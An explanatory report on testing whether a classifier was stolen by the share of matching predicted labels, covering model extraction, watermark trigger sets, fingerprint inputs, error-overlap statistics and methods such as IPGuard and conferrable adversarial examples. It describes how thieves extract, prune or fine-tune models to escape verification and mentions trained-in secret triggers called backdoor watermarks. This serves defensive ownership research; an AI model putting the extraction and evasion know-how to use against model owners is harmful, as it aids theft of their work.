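# Detecting stolen models by the share of matching predicted labels, and the limits of the test

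## What is the matching rate, and how is it used to test for a stolen model?

The matching rate is the fraction of a fixed set of inputs on which two classifiers return the same label. A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed list of categories, such as photographs into "frog", "truck" or "ship". Owners use the matching rate to test whether someone else's classifier is a copy of theirs. They send the same inputs to both models and suspect copying if the matching rate is too high. Researchers study this problem because a good model is expensive to train but costs almost nothing to copy.

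*LiteGuard* (2026), a recent method for this kind of test, describes the usual situation. An owner trains and deploys a model, called the protected model here and the victim, source or target model in many papers. An adversary obtains it without permission, perhaps alters it slightly to hide its origin, and offers it to customers through an API, an interface that takes an input and returns an answer. The owner can send queries to the rival's model, called the suspect model, but cannot see its weights (the learned numbers that determine how a network behaves) or its training records. *Queries, Representation & Detection* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the owner has full access to its own model and training data and can query the suspect model freely.

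For each input, a classifier computes a score for every label. A service may return all the scores, such as frog 0.71, ship 0.22 and truck 0.07, which is called a soft prediction. Or it may return only the label "frog", which is called a hard prediction or hard label. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) lists five levels of access, from the label alone to the raw numbers behind the scores. The matching rate needs only the label. This is useful in practice because a thief who fears detection can easily withhold the scores, but a classification service that returned no label would be useless. However, a label carries much less information than the scores.

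### How thieves get hold of a model

The obvious way to steal a model is to take its weights. *IPCert* (Jiang, Fang and Gong) mentions breaking into the computer that stores the model and reverse-engineering a phone app that contains it. *IPGuard* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2021) adds the case of an insider who sells the model to a competitor. Large language models leak too. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Miqu, which leaked in 2024 on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

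A thief who has a model's weights has an exact copy, which matches the original on every input and is easy to detect. But the thief can fine-tune the copy, which means training it a little further so that its weights shift, or prune it, which means deleting the weights that matter least. Either step changes some of the labels while leaving the accuracy roughly the same. *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) treats both as attacks that an adversary mounts to escape verification. Cao and colleagues note that a thief may also prune a model just to fit it on a phone.

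The other way to steal a model, called model extraction, needs no break-in. The thief sends inputs to the protected model's public service, records the answers, and trains a new model on them. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls the result a substitute model; it is also known as an extracted model. Extraction can take few queries. Jagielski and colleagues trained a protected model on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 tiny colour photographs in ten classes, and it reached 95.75% accuracy. They then acted as an attacker who had the training images but not the labels. The attacker's model reached 87.98% accuracy with 250 queries and 93.29% with 4,000. Those models were small even at the time, but the survey also cites work that replicated performance like that of GPT-3.5 with minimal resources.

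An extracted model may share none of the original's weights, only its behaviour, so it is much harder to recognise than a pruned copy. One measure researchers use to judge extracted copies is "fidelity", which Jagielski and colleagues compute as the share of inputs on which the copy and the original give the same label. This is the same quantity as the matching rate, so a thief who aims for high fidelity also raises the number that the owner will later check.

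### The definition, with an example

The owner chooses *n* inputs, records the protected model's label for each one, and sends the same inputs to the suspect model. The matching rate is *m*/*n*, where *m* is the number of inputs that get the same label from both models. If the rate reaches a threshold set beforehand, the owner flags the suspect as stolen. Cao and colleagues defined the rate in this form for IPGuard, and Yang and colleagues used the same rule in 2026. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) applies the rule to language models, using answers extracted from the model's text instead of labels.

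Suppose the owner has 100 inputs and a threshold of 0.60. If a suspect model returns the protected model's label on 83 of them, its matching rate is 0.83, and the owner flags it. The owner does not flag another suspect that agrees on 12 inputs, because its matching rate is only 0.12.

The matching rate doesn't depend on whether the labels are correct. If both models label a frog "truck", that counts as a match. If the suspect correctly labels it "frog" and the protected model labels it "truck", that counts as a mismatch. The verdict also depends on the threshold the owner picked. With a threshold of 0.85, the suspect at 0.83 would have been cleared too. And the verdict depends, far more than the formula suggests, on which 100 inputs the owner sent.

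### Watermarks and fingerprints

A model's owner can prepare for theft by deliberately training the model to behave in a way that can later serve as evidence. This behaviour is called a watermark. In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) gave each of 100 abstract images a random class, such as "automobile", and mixed the images into the training data. The network learned these labels along with the ordinary ones. The secret images and their assigned labels are called the trigger set. To test a suspect model, the owner sends it the trigger images and computes the matching rate between its predictions and the assigned labels.

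To fingerprint a model, the owner trains it as usual, without planting anything in it, and then searches for inputs that it labels differently from other models. These are called fingerprint inputs.

Cao and colleagues object to watermarks because tampering with training must lower accuracy, and they consider even a 1% loss intolerable in fields like medicine and finance. The evidence that the loss is serious is mixed. They cite a watermarking scheme that lost half a percentage point after its designers embedded only 20 inputs in a model for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. But in experiments by Adi and colleagues, the watermarked CIFAR-10 model scored 93.81% on test data, compared with 93.42% for the plain one. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes, the watermark reduced accuracy by about a third of a point. A better argument for fingerprints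 is that they can come from any finished model, whereas a watermark has to be added before the theft and so can't help an owner whose unmarked model is already in circulation. A thief may also try to remove a watermark by further training.

Fingerprinting is limited by whatever distinctive behaviour the owner's model happens to have. Godinot and colleagues point out that, unlike watermarking, it has no theoretical guarantee on how often it will flag the wrong model, so the evidence for its reliability comes entirely from experiments.

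Liu and colleagues distinguish watermarks, which are embedded in a model, from fingerprints, which are intrinsic to it, and this report does the same. They found that papers on language models do not always follow this distinction. One paper calls a trained-in response to a secret trigger "instructional fingerprinting", and another calls the same kind of mechanism "backdoor watermarking".

### The same fraction on three kinds of input

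An owner can compute *m*/*n* the same way on ordinary test data, a trigger set or fingerprint inputs, but the result means something different for each.

Adi and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 model with a watermark from the start and another without one. Neither is a copy of the other. One model misclassified 6.19% of the ordinary test images and the other 6.58%. Even if they never misclassified the same image, both would be right, and so agree, on at least 87% of the test set. The watermarked model gave the assigned label for all 100 trigger images, while the unwatermarked model did so for 7. The matching rate of these two unrelated models is therefore at least 0.87 on the test images but only 0.07 on the trigger images.

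A high rate on ordinary test data therefore shows mainly that both models are accurate, and it hardly distinguishes real theft. The model that Jagielski and colleagues extracted with 4,000 queries agreed with its original on 93.99% of CIFAR-10 test images, not far above the minimum possible rate for two independently trained models of similar accuracy.

An independent model is one trained without any use of the protected model, even if the data and architecture were the same. On a trigger set with random labels, it should match only by chance, about one time in ten when there are ten classes and one time in a hundred when there are a hundred. To check this, Jiang and colleagues trained 50 independent models for each of three datasets, using different random starting weights, and computed their matching rates with a protected model on 100 trigger images and on 100 fingerprint inputs. MNIST,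 in the table, is a collection of handwritten digits.

| Inputs | Dataset | Classes | Median rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger set | CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Trigger set | CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Trigger set | MNIST | 10 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Fingerprint inputs | CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| Fingerprint inputs | CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Fingerprint inputs | MNIST | 10 | 0.02 | 0.11 |

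The median matching rates on the trigger sets are almost exactly what guessing would produce. A suspect model that scores 0.80 on a trigger set has learned a list of arbitrary labels, and the only plausible source is the owner's model.

The fingerprint rates are low for a different reason, which involves the decision boundary. Every possible image can be treated as a point in a very large space. A classifier divides that space into regions, one or more for each label, and the decision boundary is the set of points where the label changes. Two models can agree on nearly every real photograph and still have different boundaries. Yang and colleagues build on the observation that boundaries are highly specific to a model, even among models that share a training set.

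An adversarial example is an input altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gives it a wrong label. In the standard formulation, the attacker starts from an image *x* with the correct label *y* and looks for the smallest change that makes the model return anything other than *y*. The change moves the image across that model's decision boundary. Another model's boundary is different, so the altered image usually keeps its old label there. The owner of a protected model can therefore alter a photograph of a frog until the model returns "truck", and save the image with that label. A copy of the model should also return "truck", while an independent model will most likely return "frog". A high matching rate on a hundred such images means that the suspect model's boundary closely follows the protected model's around most of them.

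Not every fingerprint input is an adversarial example. Godinot and colleagues use unaltered images that the protected model happens to get wrong.

### Missed copies and false accusations

The test can fail by clearing a stolen model (a false negative) or by flagging an independent one (a false positive). A method with few false negatives is called robust, because it still recognises the model after a thief has altered it. A method with few false positives has uniqueness. Yang and colleagues define both properties for each input. An input is robust if every pirated version of the protected model returns the recorded label, and unique if independent models are unlikely to return it. Researchers cannot test every possible pirated or independent model, so they build a few dozen of each and hope that these are representative.

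What "robust" means in a given paper depends on which altered copies are in the collection. Godinot and colleagues count extracted models among the copies that a robust test should catch. Cao and colleagues tested fine-tuning, retraining and pruning, and left extraction for later work.

There is a tradeoff between robustness, which means still detecting a stolen model after it has been modified, and uniqueness, which means not flagging independent models. Raising the threshold reduces false accusations but misses more stolen models. The choice of inputs involves the same tradeoff. A little fine-tuning may change the label of an image right at the decision boundary, even in a true copy, but independent models start to give the same label when the image is far from the boundary.

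The errors also differ in how much harm they do. Godinot and colleagues regard false accusations as damaging to the owner, so they score each method by the share of stolen models it catches while flagging at most 5% of unrelated ones. Cao and colleagues treat a flag as a reason to gather other evidence and perhaps file a lawsuit, which seems appropriate.

*SDBF* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2025) reverses the logic of this test to detect tampering instead of theft. An owner checks its own model on a cloud provider's machines, using inputs whose labels flip at the slightest change to the model, and takes any mismatch as a sign that someone has interfered with it.

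## Why do ordinary test inputs say little, and why do shared mistakes say more?

On ordinary test data, the matching rate mostly reflects how accurate the two models are. Inputs that the protected model gets wrong are more useful, because a suspect model that labels them correctly produces a mismatch. But real classifiers also make many of the same mistakes without copying, which weakens the evidence from a shared mistake.

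### How much any two classifiers must agree

If the protected model has accuracy *a* on a set of inputs and the suspect model has accuracy *b* on the same set, their matching rate must be at least *a* + *b* − 1 (or zero, if that is negative). This is the share of inputs that both models get right if they never err on the same input. The 87% minimum for Adi and colleagues' two CIFAR-10 models came from this calculation.

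The matching rate also has a maximum. If one model is right on 95% of the inputs and the other on 90%, then on at least 5% of the inputs the first is right and the second is wrong, so their labels differ. For models with accuracies *a* and *b*, the matching rate is therefore at most 1 − |*a* − *b*|. Two models reach this maximum when the weaker one makes all of the stronger one's mistakes, with the same wrong labels, plus some of its own.

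Where a pair falls between these limits depends on how their errors overlap. The simplest assumption is that the models err independently and that their errors spread evenly over the wrong labels. With *C* classes, there are *C* − 1 wrong labels for each input. Both models are right with probability *ab*. Both are wrong with probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), and then they pick the same wrong label one time in *C* − 1. The expected matching rate is

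*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)/(*C* − 1).

If two models with 95% accuracy on a ten-class task make independent mistakes, spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, their expected matching rate is 0.9025 + 0.0025/9, or about 0.903. The rate for such a pair can range from 0.90 to 1, so an owner who took 0.90 as a sign of theft would accuse every equally accurate rival. Nearly all of the 0.903 comes from inputs that both models get right. Shared mistakes add less than one input in 3,000.

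*More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), which compares vision models with people, makes the same objection to counting raw agreement. Two observers who answer independently and are each right 95% of the time will be both right or both wrong on 90.5% of the questions. "Overlap therefore mostly restates accuracy." (The figure is slightly above 0.903 because it counts two different wrong answers as agreement.)

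### How much independent models agree in practice

Real classifiers agree more than this because their errors are not independent. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet classifiers with an average accuracy of 75.6%. Across all 2,145 pairs, the two models were both right or both wrong on an average of 85% of images, whereas independent errors would have given 62%.

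Their measure counts two models as agreeing whenever both are wrong, even if one calls a frog "truck" and the other "ship", so it can exceed the matching rate. For a pair with average accuracy, a similarity of 0.85 means that both are right on about 68% of the images and both wrong on about 17%, so the matching rate is between 0.68 and 0.85. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only about 6%.

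More accurate models also share more mistakes than they would if their errors were independent. Mania and colleagues randomly chose 20 networks from an automated search over CIFAR-10 designs. Their mean accuracy was 96.8%, and on average two of them were both right or both wrong on 97.5% of the images, compared with about 93.8% for independent errors. These figures imply a matching rate of at least 0.955 for a typical pair, since two models that are both right predict the same label.

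The errors also tend to be nested. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) examined 66 ImageNet models and found that the more accurate a model is, the more it tends to "dominate" weaker ones, meaning that they are rarely right where it is wrong. This pushes agreement towards its maximum of 1 − |*a* − *b*|, where *a* and *b* are the two models' accuracies.

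An obvious response is to subtract the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, did this with a statistic called error consistency, or κ. If two models are both right or both wrong on a fraction *o* of the inputs, and independent errors would give *e* = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), then

κ = (*o* − *e*)/(1 − *e*).

κ is 0 when the errors overlap only as much as chance predicts, and 1 when they fall on exactly the same inputs. The averages from Mania and colleagues give (0.85 − 0.62)/(1 − 0.62), or about 0.6. As *More Accurate, Less Human* points out, the numerator equals twice the covariance between the two sets of right and wrong answers, so κ measures how far the two observers find the same inputs difficult.

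Unrelated networks can have a high κ. Geirhos and colleagues compared sixteen image classifiers trained on ImageNet. On a set of line drawings, the highest κ was 0.793, between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which come from different families and have 121 and 18 layers. On images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, two networks of quite different design reached 0.711, while pairs of people averaged 0.331. So an owner who used κ instead of the matching rate would still have to expect values around 0.7 from models that nobody copied.

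κ doesn't remove the effect of accuracy completely either, as *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) discusses. Suppose one model is 95% accurate and another is 85% accurate. Even if the weaker model gets wrong every input that the stronger one does, κ can't exceed 0.46. The same work stresses that a κ computed from a limited number of inputs is uncertain, and that comparisons should take this into account.

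The closest measurement to an ownership test is in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021), which counted how often two separately trained networks with the same architecture gave different labels. If each network has a test error of 5%, they could disagree on anywhere from 0% of inputs (they make identical errors) to 10% (they never err on the same input). On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographed house numbers), the disagreement rate was close to the test error. This held even when both networks learned from the same images and differed only in their random starting weights or the order of the data. So two separately trained networks with 95% accuracy match on about 95% of ordinary inputs, rather than the 90.3% expected if their errors were unrelated.

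This makes ordinary test data look even weaker as evidence, because a stolen model may match its original only about as often as an unrelated model would. The model that Jagielski and colleagues extracted with 4,000 queries matched its original on 93.99% of test images. The two models' error rates average about 5.5%, and by the rule of thumb from Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, an unrelated pair with that average error would match on about 94.5%. The comparison is rough because the rule comes from pairs that share an architecture and have nearly equal accuracy.

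Agreement between independent models can also be much lower. *Page image classifier fine-tuned on century-spanning archives of scanned documents* (2026) ran several models over 649,508 unlabelled archive pages and compared their labels. Five image-only models with different architectures agreed with each other on more than 90% of the pages. Models based on CLIP, which match images to written descriptions, agreed with the image-only models on less than 65%. Two CLIP models working from different descriptions of the categories agreed on as little as 19%. An owner therefore has to measure the normal matching rate on independent models that resemble the suspect, rather than take it from the literature.

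### Why independent models share mistakes

*Trivial or impossible* (Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, 2021) looked for the cause by training variants of one ImageNet network, changing one thing at a time: the optimiser, the starting weights, the order of the data, the architecture, or the training images. κ was around 0.7 whatever was changed. A different architecture made no more difference than random variation in the hardware.

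They attribute this to large differences in difficulty among the images. All 13 networks got the same 48.2% of the validation images right and the same 14.3% wrong. The pattern held in a second group of 11 models, chosen to be as different from one another as possible. For this group, 46.0% of the images were "trivial", meaning that at most one model failed, and 11.5% were "impossible", meaning that at most one succeeded. The models could differ much only on the remaining 42.5%.

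When Meding and colleagues removed the trivial and impossible images, κ fell sharply, in many cases to nearly zero. Part of that fall was inevitable because the models had agreed on the removed images. Any two models could still have succeeded and failed together on the remaining images, but often they did so no more than chance would predict. Models with quite different decision boundaries can therefore get similar results on a whole test set.

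Queries on trivial images are wasted in an ownership test. Stolen and independent models both label them correctly, so the images raise every suspect model's matching rate by about the same amount.

### Testing only the protected model's mistakes

The simplest remedy is to send only inputs that the protected model gets wrong. Godinot and colleagues call their version the Anna Karenina Heuristic, after the novel's opening line that happy families are all alike while each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. The owner picks a random labelled input that the protected model misclassifies and sends it to the suspect model. If the suspect returns the same wrong label, the owner flags the suspect as stolen, and otherwise clears it. The inputs are ordinary images that need no special construction, yet on two existing benchmarks the heuristic did about as well as much more complicated fingerprints.

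If errors really were independent and evenly spread, the heuristic would be extremely powerful. A suspect with 95% accuracy on ten classes would match a given mistake with probability 0.05/9, or about 0.006, compared with 0.903 for a random input. Since real errors overlap, Godinot and colleagues proved a guarantee that doesn't assume independence. Let *d* be the share of all inputs on which the two models return different labels. On a random input that the protected model gets wrong, the suspect returns a different label with probability at least

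(*d* − (1 − *b*))/(1 − *a*).

The proof divides the disagreements into two groups, according to whether the protected model is right or wrong:

*d* = Pr(labels differ, protected model wrong) + Pr(labels differ, protected model right).

If the protected model is right and the suspect gives a different label, the suspect must be wrong. The suspect is wrong on a fraction 1 − *b* of inputs, so the last term is at most 1 − *b*. The first term is therefore at least *d* − (1 − *b*). The protected model is wrong on a fraction 1 − *a* of inputs, so dividing the first term by 1 − *a* gives the share of its mistakes on which the labels differ.

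For example, suppose two models each have 95% accuracy and disagree on 80 of 1,000 inputs, so *a* = *b* = 0.95 and *d* = 0.08. The suspect makes 50 mistakes, so at most 50 of the disagreements can occur where the protected model is right. The other 30 or more must be among the protected model's own 50 mistakes. An input chosen at random from those mistakes therefore has at least a 0.6 probability of showing a disagreement, compared with 0.08 for one chosen from all 1,000 inputs.

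The bound is uninformative when *d* is no larger than 1 − *b*, because the suspect's own errors could then account for every disagreement. This case is common. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues report that two independent networks of the same kind disagree at about the rate of their test error, which makes *d* roughly equal to 1 − *b* and the bound roughly zero. Such networks are also the models that an owner is most likely to mistake for copies.

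But the situation is better than the bound implies, because the proof allows all 50 of the suspect's mistakes to fall on inputs the protected model gets right. In that case, the two models would share no mistakes and would disagree on 100 inputs instead of 80.

A fuller count goes as follows. Suppose the models make the same mistake, with the same wrong label, on *s* of the 1,000 inputs. Each then has 50 − *s* other mistakes, and every disagreement involves at least one of these. So there are at most 100 − 2*s* disagreements. Since there are 80, *s* is at most 10, and the suspect must differ on at least 40 of the protected model's 50 mistakes. The probability is at least 0.8 instead of 0.6. In general, the same count gives a lower bound of

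(*d* + *b* − *a*)/(2(1 − *a*)).

The table compares the two bounds for a pair of models that are each 95% accurate. The first column also gives the chance that a random input shows a difference between the models.

| Disagreement on all inputs (*d*) | Bound of Godinot and colleagues | Bound from the fuller count |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.50 |
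| 0.04 | empty | 0.40 |

So a near-twin with *d* = 0.05 differs from the protected model on only 5% of ordinary inputs but on at least half of its mistakes, which makes mistakes the better test inputs. Even so, an independent near-twin might match on as many as half of them. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues sometimes found that networks trained on the same data disagreed at a rate somewhat below the test error, which raises that maximum to about 60%. The owner therefore can't assume that an independent model will match only as often as guessing would.

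Both bounds also apply to any two models, whether or not one was stolen from the other. For the model that Jagielski and colleagues extracted, *a* = 0.9575, *b* = 0.9329 and *d* = 0.0601. By the fuller count, this stolen model matched its original on at most 58% of the original's mistakes. An independent near-twin could match about as many. The heuristic separates exact copies from all other models, but it is not guaranteed to identify a copy trained on the original's answers.

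### What repeated queries achieve

One query is rarely enough, so Godinot and colleagues recommend repeating the test and taking a majority vote. They write that this reduces the "False Negative Rate" exponentially, which is confusing because their result shows that the heuristic never misses an exact copy, however many queries the owner sends. Repetition can reduce only the rate of false accusations.

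Suppose an independent model gives the same wrong label on 40% of the protected model's mistakes. If the owner tests it on one of those mistakes, drawn at random, and flags it for matching, the chance of a false accusation is 40%. If the owner draws five mistakes and flags the model only when all five labels match, the chance falls to 0.4⁵, or about 1%. With ten mistakes, it is about 0.01%. An exact copy is still always caught, because it matches on every mistake.

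A majority vote reduces false accusations much more slowly. It wrongly flags the same independent model 32% of the time with five queries and 15% of the time with 25. It also works only if independent models match less than half the time. If a very similar independent model matches on 55% of the mistakes, adding queries makes a false accusation more likely, and eventually almost certain.

Allowing some mismatches helps because thieves alter their copies. If a pruned copy keeps the original label on 90% of the chosen inputs, a rule that requires all ten queries to match would detect it only about 35% of the time. A majority vote would almost never miss it.

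### Choosing among natural inputs

Some of the protected model's apparent mistakes will be correct predictions, counted as mistakes because the dataset's label is wrong. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) checked how common wrong labels are among ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which people have relabelled since the dataset's release. Of the original labels, 11.1% are wrong, rising to 28% among the images that one standard network, a ResNet-50, misclassifies. Of the 103 classifiers Guo tested, 66 were trained with ImageNet's own labels. Among the 1,892 images that all 66 get "wrong", 61% have a wrong label.

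On such an image, the protected model's supposed mistake may be the right answer, which any good independent model is likely to give too. A match there is therefore not evidence of copying, although the bounds remain true because they hold for whatever labels the owner uses to compute *a* and *b*.

Wrong labels matter more as models improve, because they can account for a larger share of the apparent mistakes. Guo counts 0.8% of the labels in CIFAR-10's test set of 10,000 images as wrong, or about 80 images. A model with 95% accuracy has 500 apparent mistakes, so at most 16% of them can come from wrong labels. A model with 99% accuracy has only 100, and as many as 80 of them could. An owner who needs a hundred inputs can fix this by looking at the images.

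Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022), whose *FBI* method uses only unaltered images, argue that a test input can be too easy or too hard. Every model gives the same label to an input that is too easy, so an independent model may look like a copy. Predictions on an input that is too hard are close to random, so even a slight alteration to a true copy can change its label, and the owner may miss the copy. They offer this as an intuition rather than a theorem, but the point about easy inputs fits what Meding and colleagues found about trivial images. The account of hard inputs is incomplete, because some hard images lead many models to the same wrong label and so contribute to false accusations as well.

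Maho and colleagues therefore tried several ways of choosing images. The simplest was to draw at random from the whole collection. Two others mixed images that the protected model gets right with images it gets wrong, in proportions of 50/50 and 30/70. The last used entropy, a measure of how varied a set of labels is. The owner runs every available model on each image and keeps the images on which their labels vary most. This takes a lot of computation if there are many models, and the owner can't tell from high entropy whether the variation comes from unrelated models, which is useful, or from altered copies of the same model, which is harmful.

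FBI mixes images that the protected model classifies correctly with images it gets wrong, because FBI doesn't use the matching rate. When a service returns a single label, FBI records only whether that label is correct, then measures the statistical dependence between the two models' records. If the protected model were wrong on every chosen image, its record would never vary and there would be no dependence to measure. The matching rate compares the labels themselves, so it works on mistakes alone.

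Maho and colleagues also considered an easier case, in which the suspect is certain to be one of the models the owner already has, or a known variant of one. The owner can then choose the image that is expected to leave the fewest unrelated models as candidates if the suspect is a variant of the protected model. Suppose nine of ten known variants label an image "truck" and one labels it "ship", while five of a hundred unrelated models label it "truck", five "ship" and ninety "frog". If the suspect is one of the variants, either label leaves five unrelated models as candidates. After each answer, the owner repeats the calculation with the models that are left.

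In experiments with 35 ImageNet models and their variants, more than 1,000 networks in all, this procedure needed at most three queries when it succeeded, and usually only one. But when the service returned one label, only 0.28% of the images could be used to determine in a single query whether a suspect belonged to a given model's family. These results are also a best case, because a real rival's model may not be in the owner's collection.

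*Are You Stealing My Model?* (Guan, Liang and He, 2022) proposes SAC-w, which chooses test images by simulating extraction. The owner trains several surrogate models on the protected model's outputs, then keeps only the images that the protected model and all the surrogates get wrong. These mistakes tend to survive extraction, so a real thief's model is more likely to repeat them. The owner can also train some independent models and keep only the remaining images that those models get right.

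The optional second filter seems well worth using. The first requires many models to fail, and Guo found that this kind of filter collects mislabelled images. A good independent model will usually give such an image its true label, which counts as wrong, so the second filter removes it. It also removes images that mislead every model in the same way. SAC-w requires only that the surrogates be wrong. For use with the matching rate, the owner also needs to require that they return the protected model's own wrong label.

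The benefit of the surrogates is harder to judge. On CIFAR-10, Guan and colleagues measured the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen stolen model looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen independent one. For models extracted from labels alone, SAC-w, which uses surrogates to select images, had an AUC of 1.00, while images chosen only because the protected model got them wrong gave 0.88, the same as ordinary images. But the comparison was uneven, because the two simpler selections started from 100 images, of which a model with 87.3% accuracy would get only about 13 wrong, while SAC-w usually needs thousands of images to choose from. The scores also came from correlations between a model's outputs on different images, rather than from matching labels. Once the owner has found suitable images, few are needed. Guan and colleagues report that 50 misclassified images were enough to detect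 several kinds of theft.

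## How are test inputs built near the decision boundary?

An accurate classifier makes few mistakes on ordinary images, and independent models make some of the same mistakes. An owner can build better test inputs by altering images until the protected model changes its label. Because the owner has the model's weights, they can calculate how each pixel affects each label's score and change the pixels accordingly. The hard part is deciding how far past the decision boundary to push the image.

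### How IPGuard builds an input

IPGuard, the method of Cao and colleagues, works with logits. These are the raw scores that a classifier computes for the labels before it converts them into probabilities. The label with the highest logit also has the highest probability, so it is the one the classifier returns. If *Z*ᵢ is the logit for label *i*, the decision boundary consists of all inputs on which two labels tie for the highest logit. Such inputs make up a negligible share of all possible images, and an owner who drew images at random would almost never find one. IPGuard uses a directed search instead:

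1. Pick two labels, *i* and *j*, such as "frog" and "truck".
2. Start from an image *x* that the protected model labels *i*.
3. Change the pixels of *x* step by step to minimise ReLU(*Z*ᵢ − *Z*ⱼ + *k*) + ReLU(max *Z*ₜ − *Z*ᵢ), where *t* runs over all the other labels.
4. Stop when the sum reaches zero, and save the image with its new label, *j*.

ReLU(*s*) equals *s* when *s* is positive and zero otherwise, so each term is a penalty that is zero once a condition is met. ReLU(*Z*ᵢ − *Z*ⱼ + *k*) is zero when "truck" scores at least *k* higher than "frog". ReLU(max *Z*ₜ − *Z*ᵢ) is zero when no third label, such as "ship", scores higher than "frog". When both terms are zero, the model predicts "truck" with "frog" as the runner-up, so the image is on the truck side of the boundary between those two labels.

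Suppose a photograph of a frog has logits of 9 for "frog", 3 for "ship" and 1 for "truck", and the owner sets *k* to 5. The sum starts at (9 − 1 + 5) + 0 = 13. The owner then adjusts the pixels in the direction that reduces the sum fastest. If the logits reach 8 for "truck", 3 for "frog" and 2 for "ship", the sum is zero and the search stops. A lead larger than *k* would not reduce the sum further, so the search moves the image no further into the "truck" region than that lead requires.

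A larger *k* makes the label harder to change. With a lead of 5, a thief's pruning could lower the "truck" logit by 2 and raise the "frog" logit by 2, and the copy would still return "truck". But a larger lead requires a larger change to the image, which makes other networks more likely to return "truck" too. Cao and colleagues found that raising *k* increased the matching rates of both copies and independent models. The copies' rates rose faster at small values of *k* and the independent models' rates rose faster at large ones, so an intermediate value worked best. No single value suits every network, because *k* measures a difference in logits rather than a distance between images, and the scale of the logits varies from one network to another.

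The best results came from starting with a training image and setting *j* to its least likely label according to the protected model. Cao and colleagues speculate that the boundary between such unlikely pairs of labels differs more from model to model.

### IPGuard's results

Cao and colleagues built 100 inputs for each protected model and found that 10,000 worked hardly any better. On CIFAR-10 they made 15 altered copies of a small network called ResNet20. They fine-tuned or partly retrained four, removed up to 40% of the weights from another four, and removed up to 7/16 of the filters, the small pattern detectors inside an image network, from the other seven. They also used 80 independent models. Fifty had the same architecture as the protected model but were trained from different starting weights, 20 were networks of other designs, and ten were random forests, which are classifiers built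 from decision trees.

| Dataset | Altered copies | Matching rates of copies | Independent models | Matching rates of independent models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 15 | 0.71–1.00 | 80 | 0.00–0.09 |
| CIFAR-100 | 14 | 0.99–1.00 | 80 | 0.00–0.02 |
| ImageNet | 10 | 0.90–1.00 | 10 | 0.00–0.01 |

Eleven of the 15 CIFAR-10 copies predicted the same label as the original model on every test input. The share of matching labels fell only under heavy filter pruning, reaching 0.71 for a copy that had also lost about three percentage points of accuracy. Any threshold from 0.10 to 0.71 would have separated copies from non-copies without error.

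Two older methods of making adversarial examples place inputs at the wrong distance from the boundary. The fast gradient sign method changes the whole image in one large step, which tends to overshoot the boundary. On CIFAR-10, copies matched on 74% to 92% of its inputs, but independent models matched on up to 78%, so no threshold could separate the two groups. An iterative version takes tiny steps and stops as soon as the label changes. Independent models then matched on at most 3% of the inputs, but the most heavily pruned copy matched on only 9%.

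A third method, by Carlini and Wagner, searches for the smallest change to an input that alters its predicted label. It separated stolen models from independent ones about as well as IPGuard did, but it took about 34 hours to build 100 ImageNet inputs, compared with about two for IPGuard. IPGuard is faster because it doesn't try to keep the change small.

These results probably overstate how well IPGuard works. Cao and colleagues chose *k* for each dataset by how well it separated the same models they then reported on, and a real owner doesn't have the thief's model to tune on. They also fine-tuned the copies on the protected model's own training data, and fine-tuning on different data would probably move the boundary more. On ImageNet, none of the independent models shared the protected model's architecture, although on CIFAR-10 the independent models with the highest matching rate did.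 They tested no extracted models. Later experiments on a wider range of copies and independent models have found much weaker separation.

### Inputs that extracted models inherit

A fine-tuned or pruned copy usually keeps a decision boundary close to the original's, but an extracted model starts from new weights and can have quite a different one. *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples* (Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum, 2019) tested IPGuard's inputs on extracted models and found an average matching rate of 17.6%, compared with 16.3% for independent models, so the test could barely distinguish the two.

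Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an image altered to fool one network also fools others. An input that transfers to every network can't distinguish a stolen model from an independent one, so Lukas and colleagues looked for inputs that transfer only to models derived from the protected one. They call these inputs conferrable. They expected such inputs to exist because an independent model learns the true labels, while an extracted model learns the protected model's labels, including the wrong ones, and may pick up some of its weaknesses too.

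To measure this, the owner trains some extracted models and some independent models. For an altered image *x* with target label *t*, Transfer is the share of a group of models that return *t*. The score is then

Confer = Transfer(extracted models) × (1 − Transfer(independent models)).

If 17 of 18 extracted models and 2 of 18 independent models return "truck", the score is 17/18 × 16/18, or about 0.84. The score is 1 only if every extracted model returns the label and no independent model does. It is 0 if all the models return the label or none do.

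Lukas and colleagues trained 18 models of each kind for CIFAR-10. Because the score counts labels, it changes in jumps and doesn't show which small changes to an image would raise it. They replaced it with a smooth version computed from the models' average outputs, and randomly dropped some of those outputs during the search. The search altered each image to raise this smooth score, change the protected model's answer, and keep the extracted models' answers close to the new one. No pixel could change by more than a set limit, ε.

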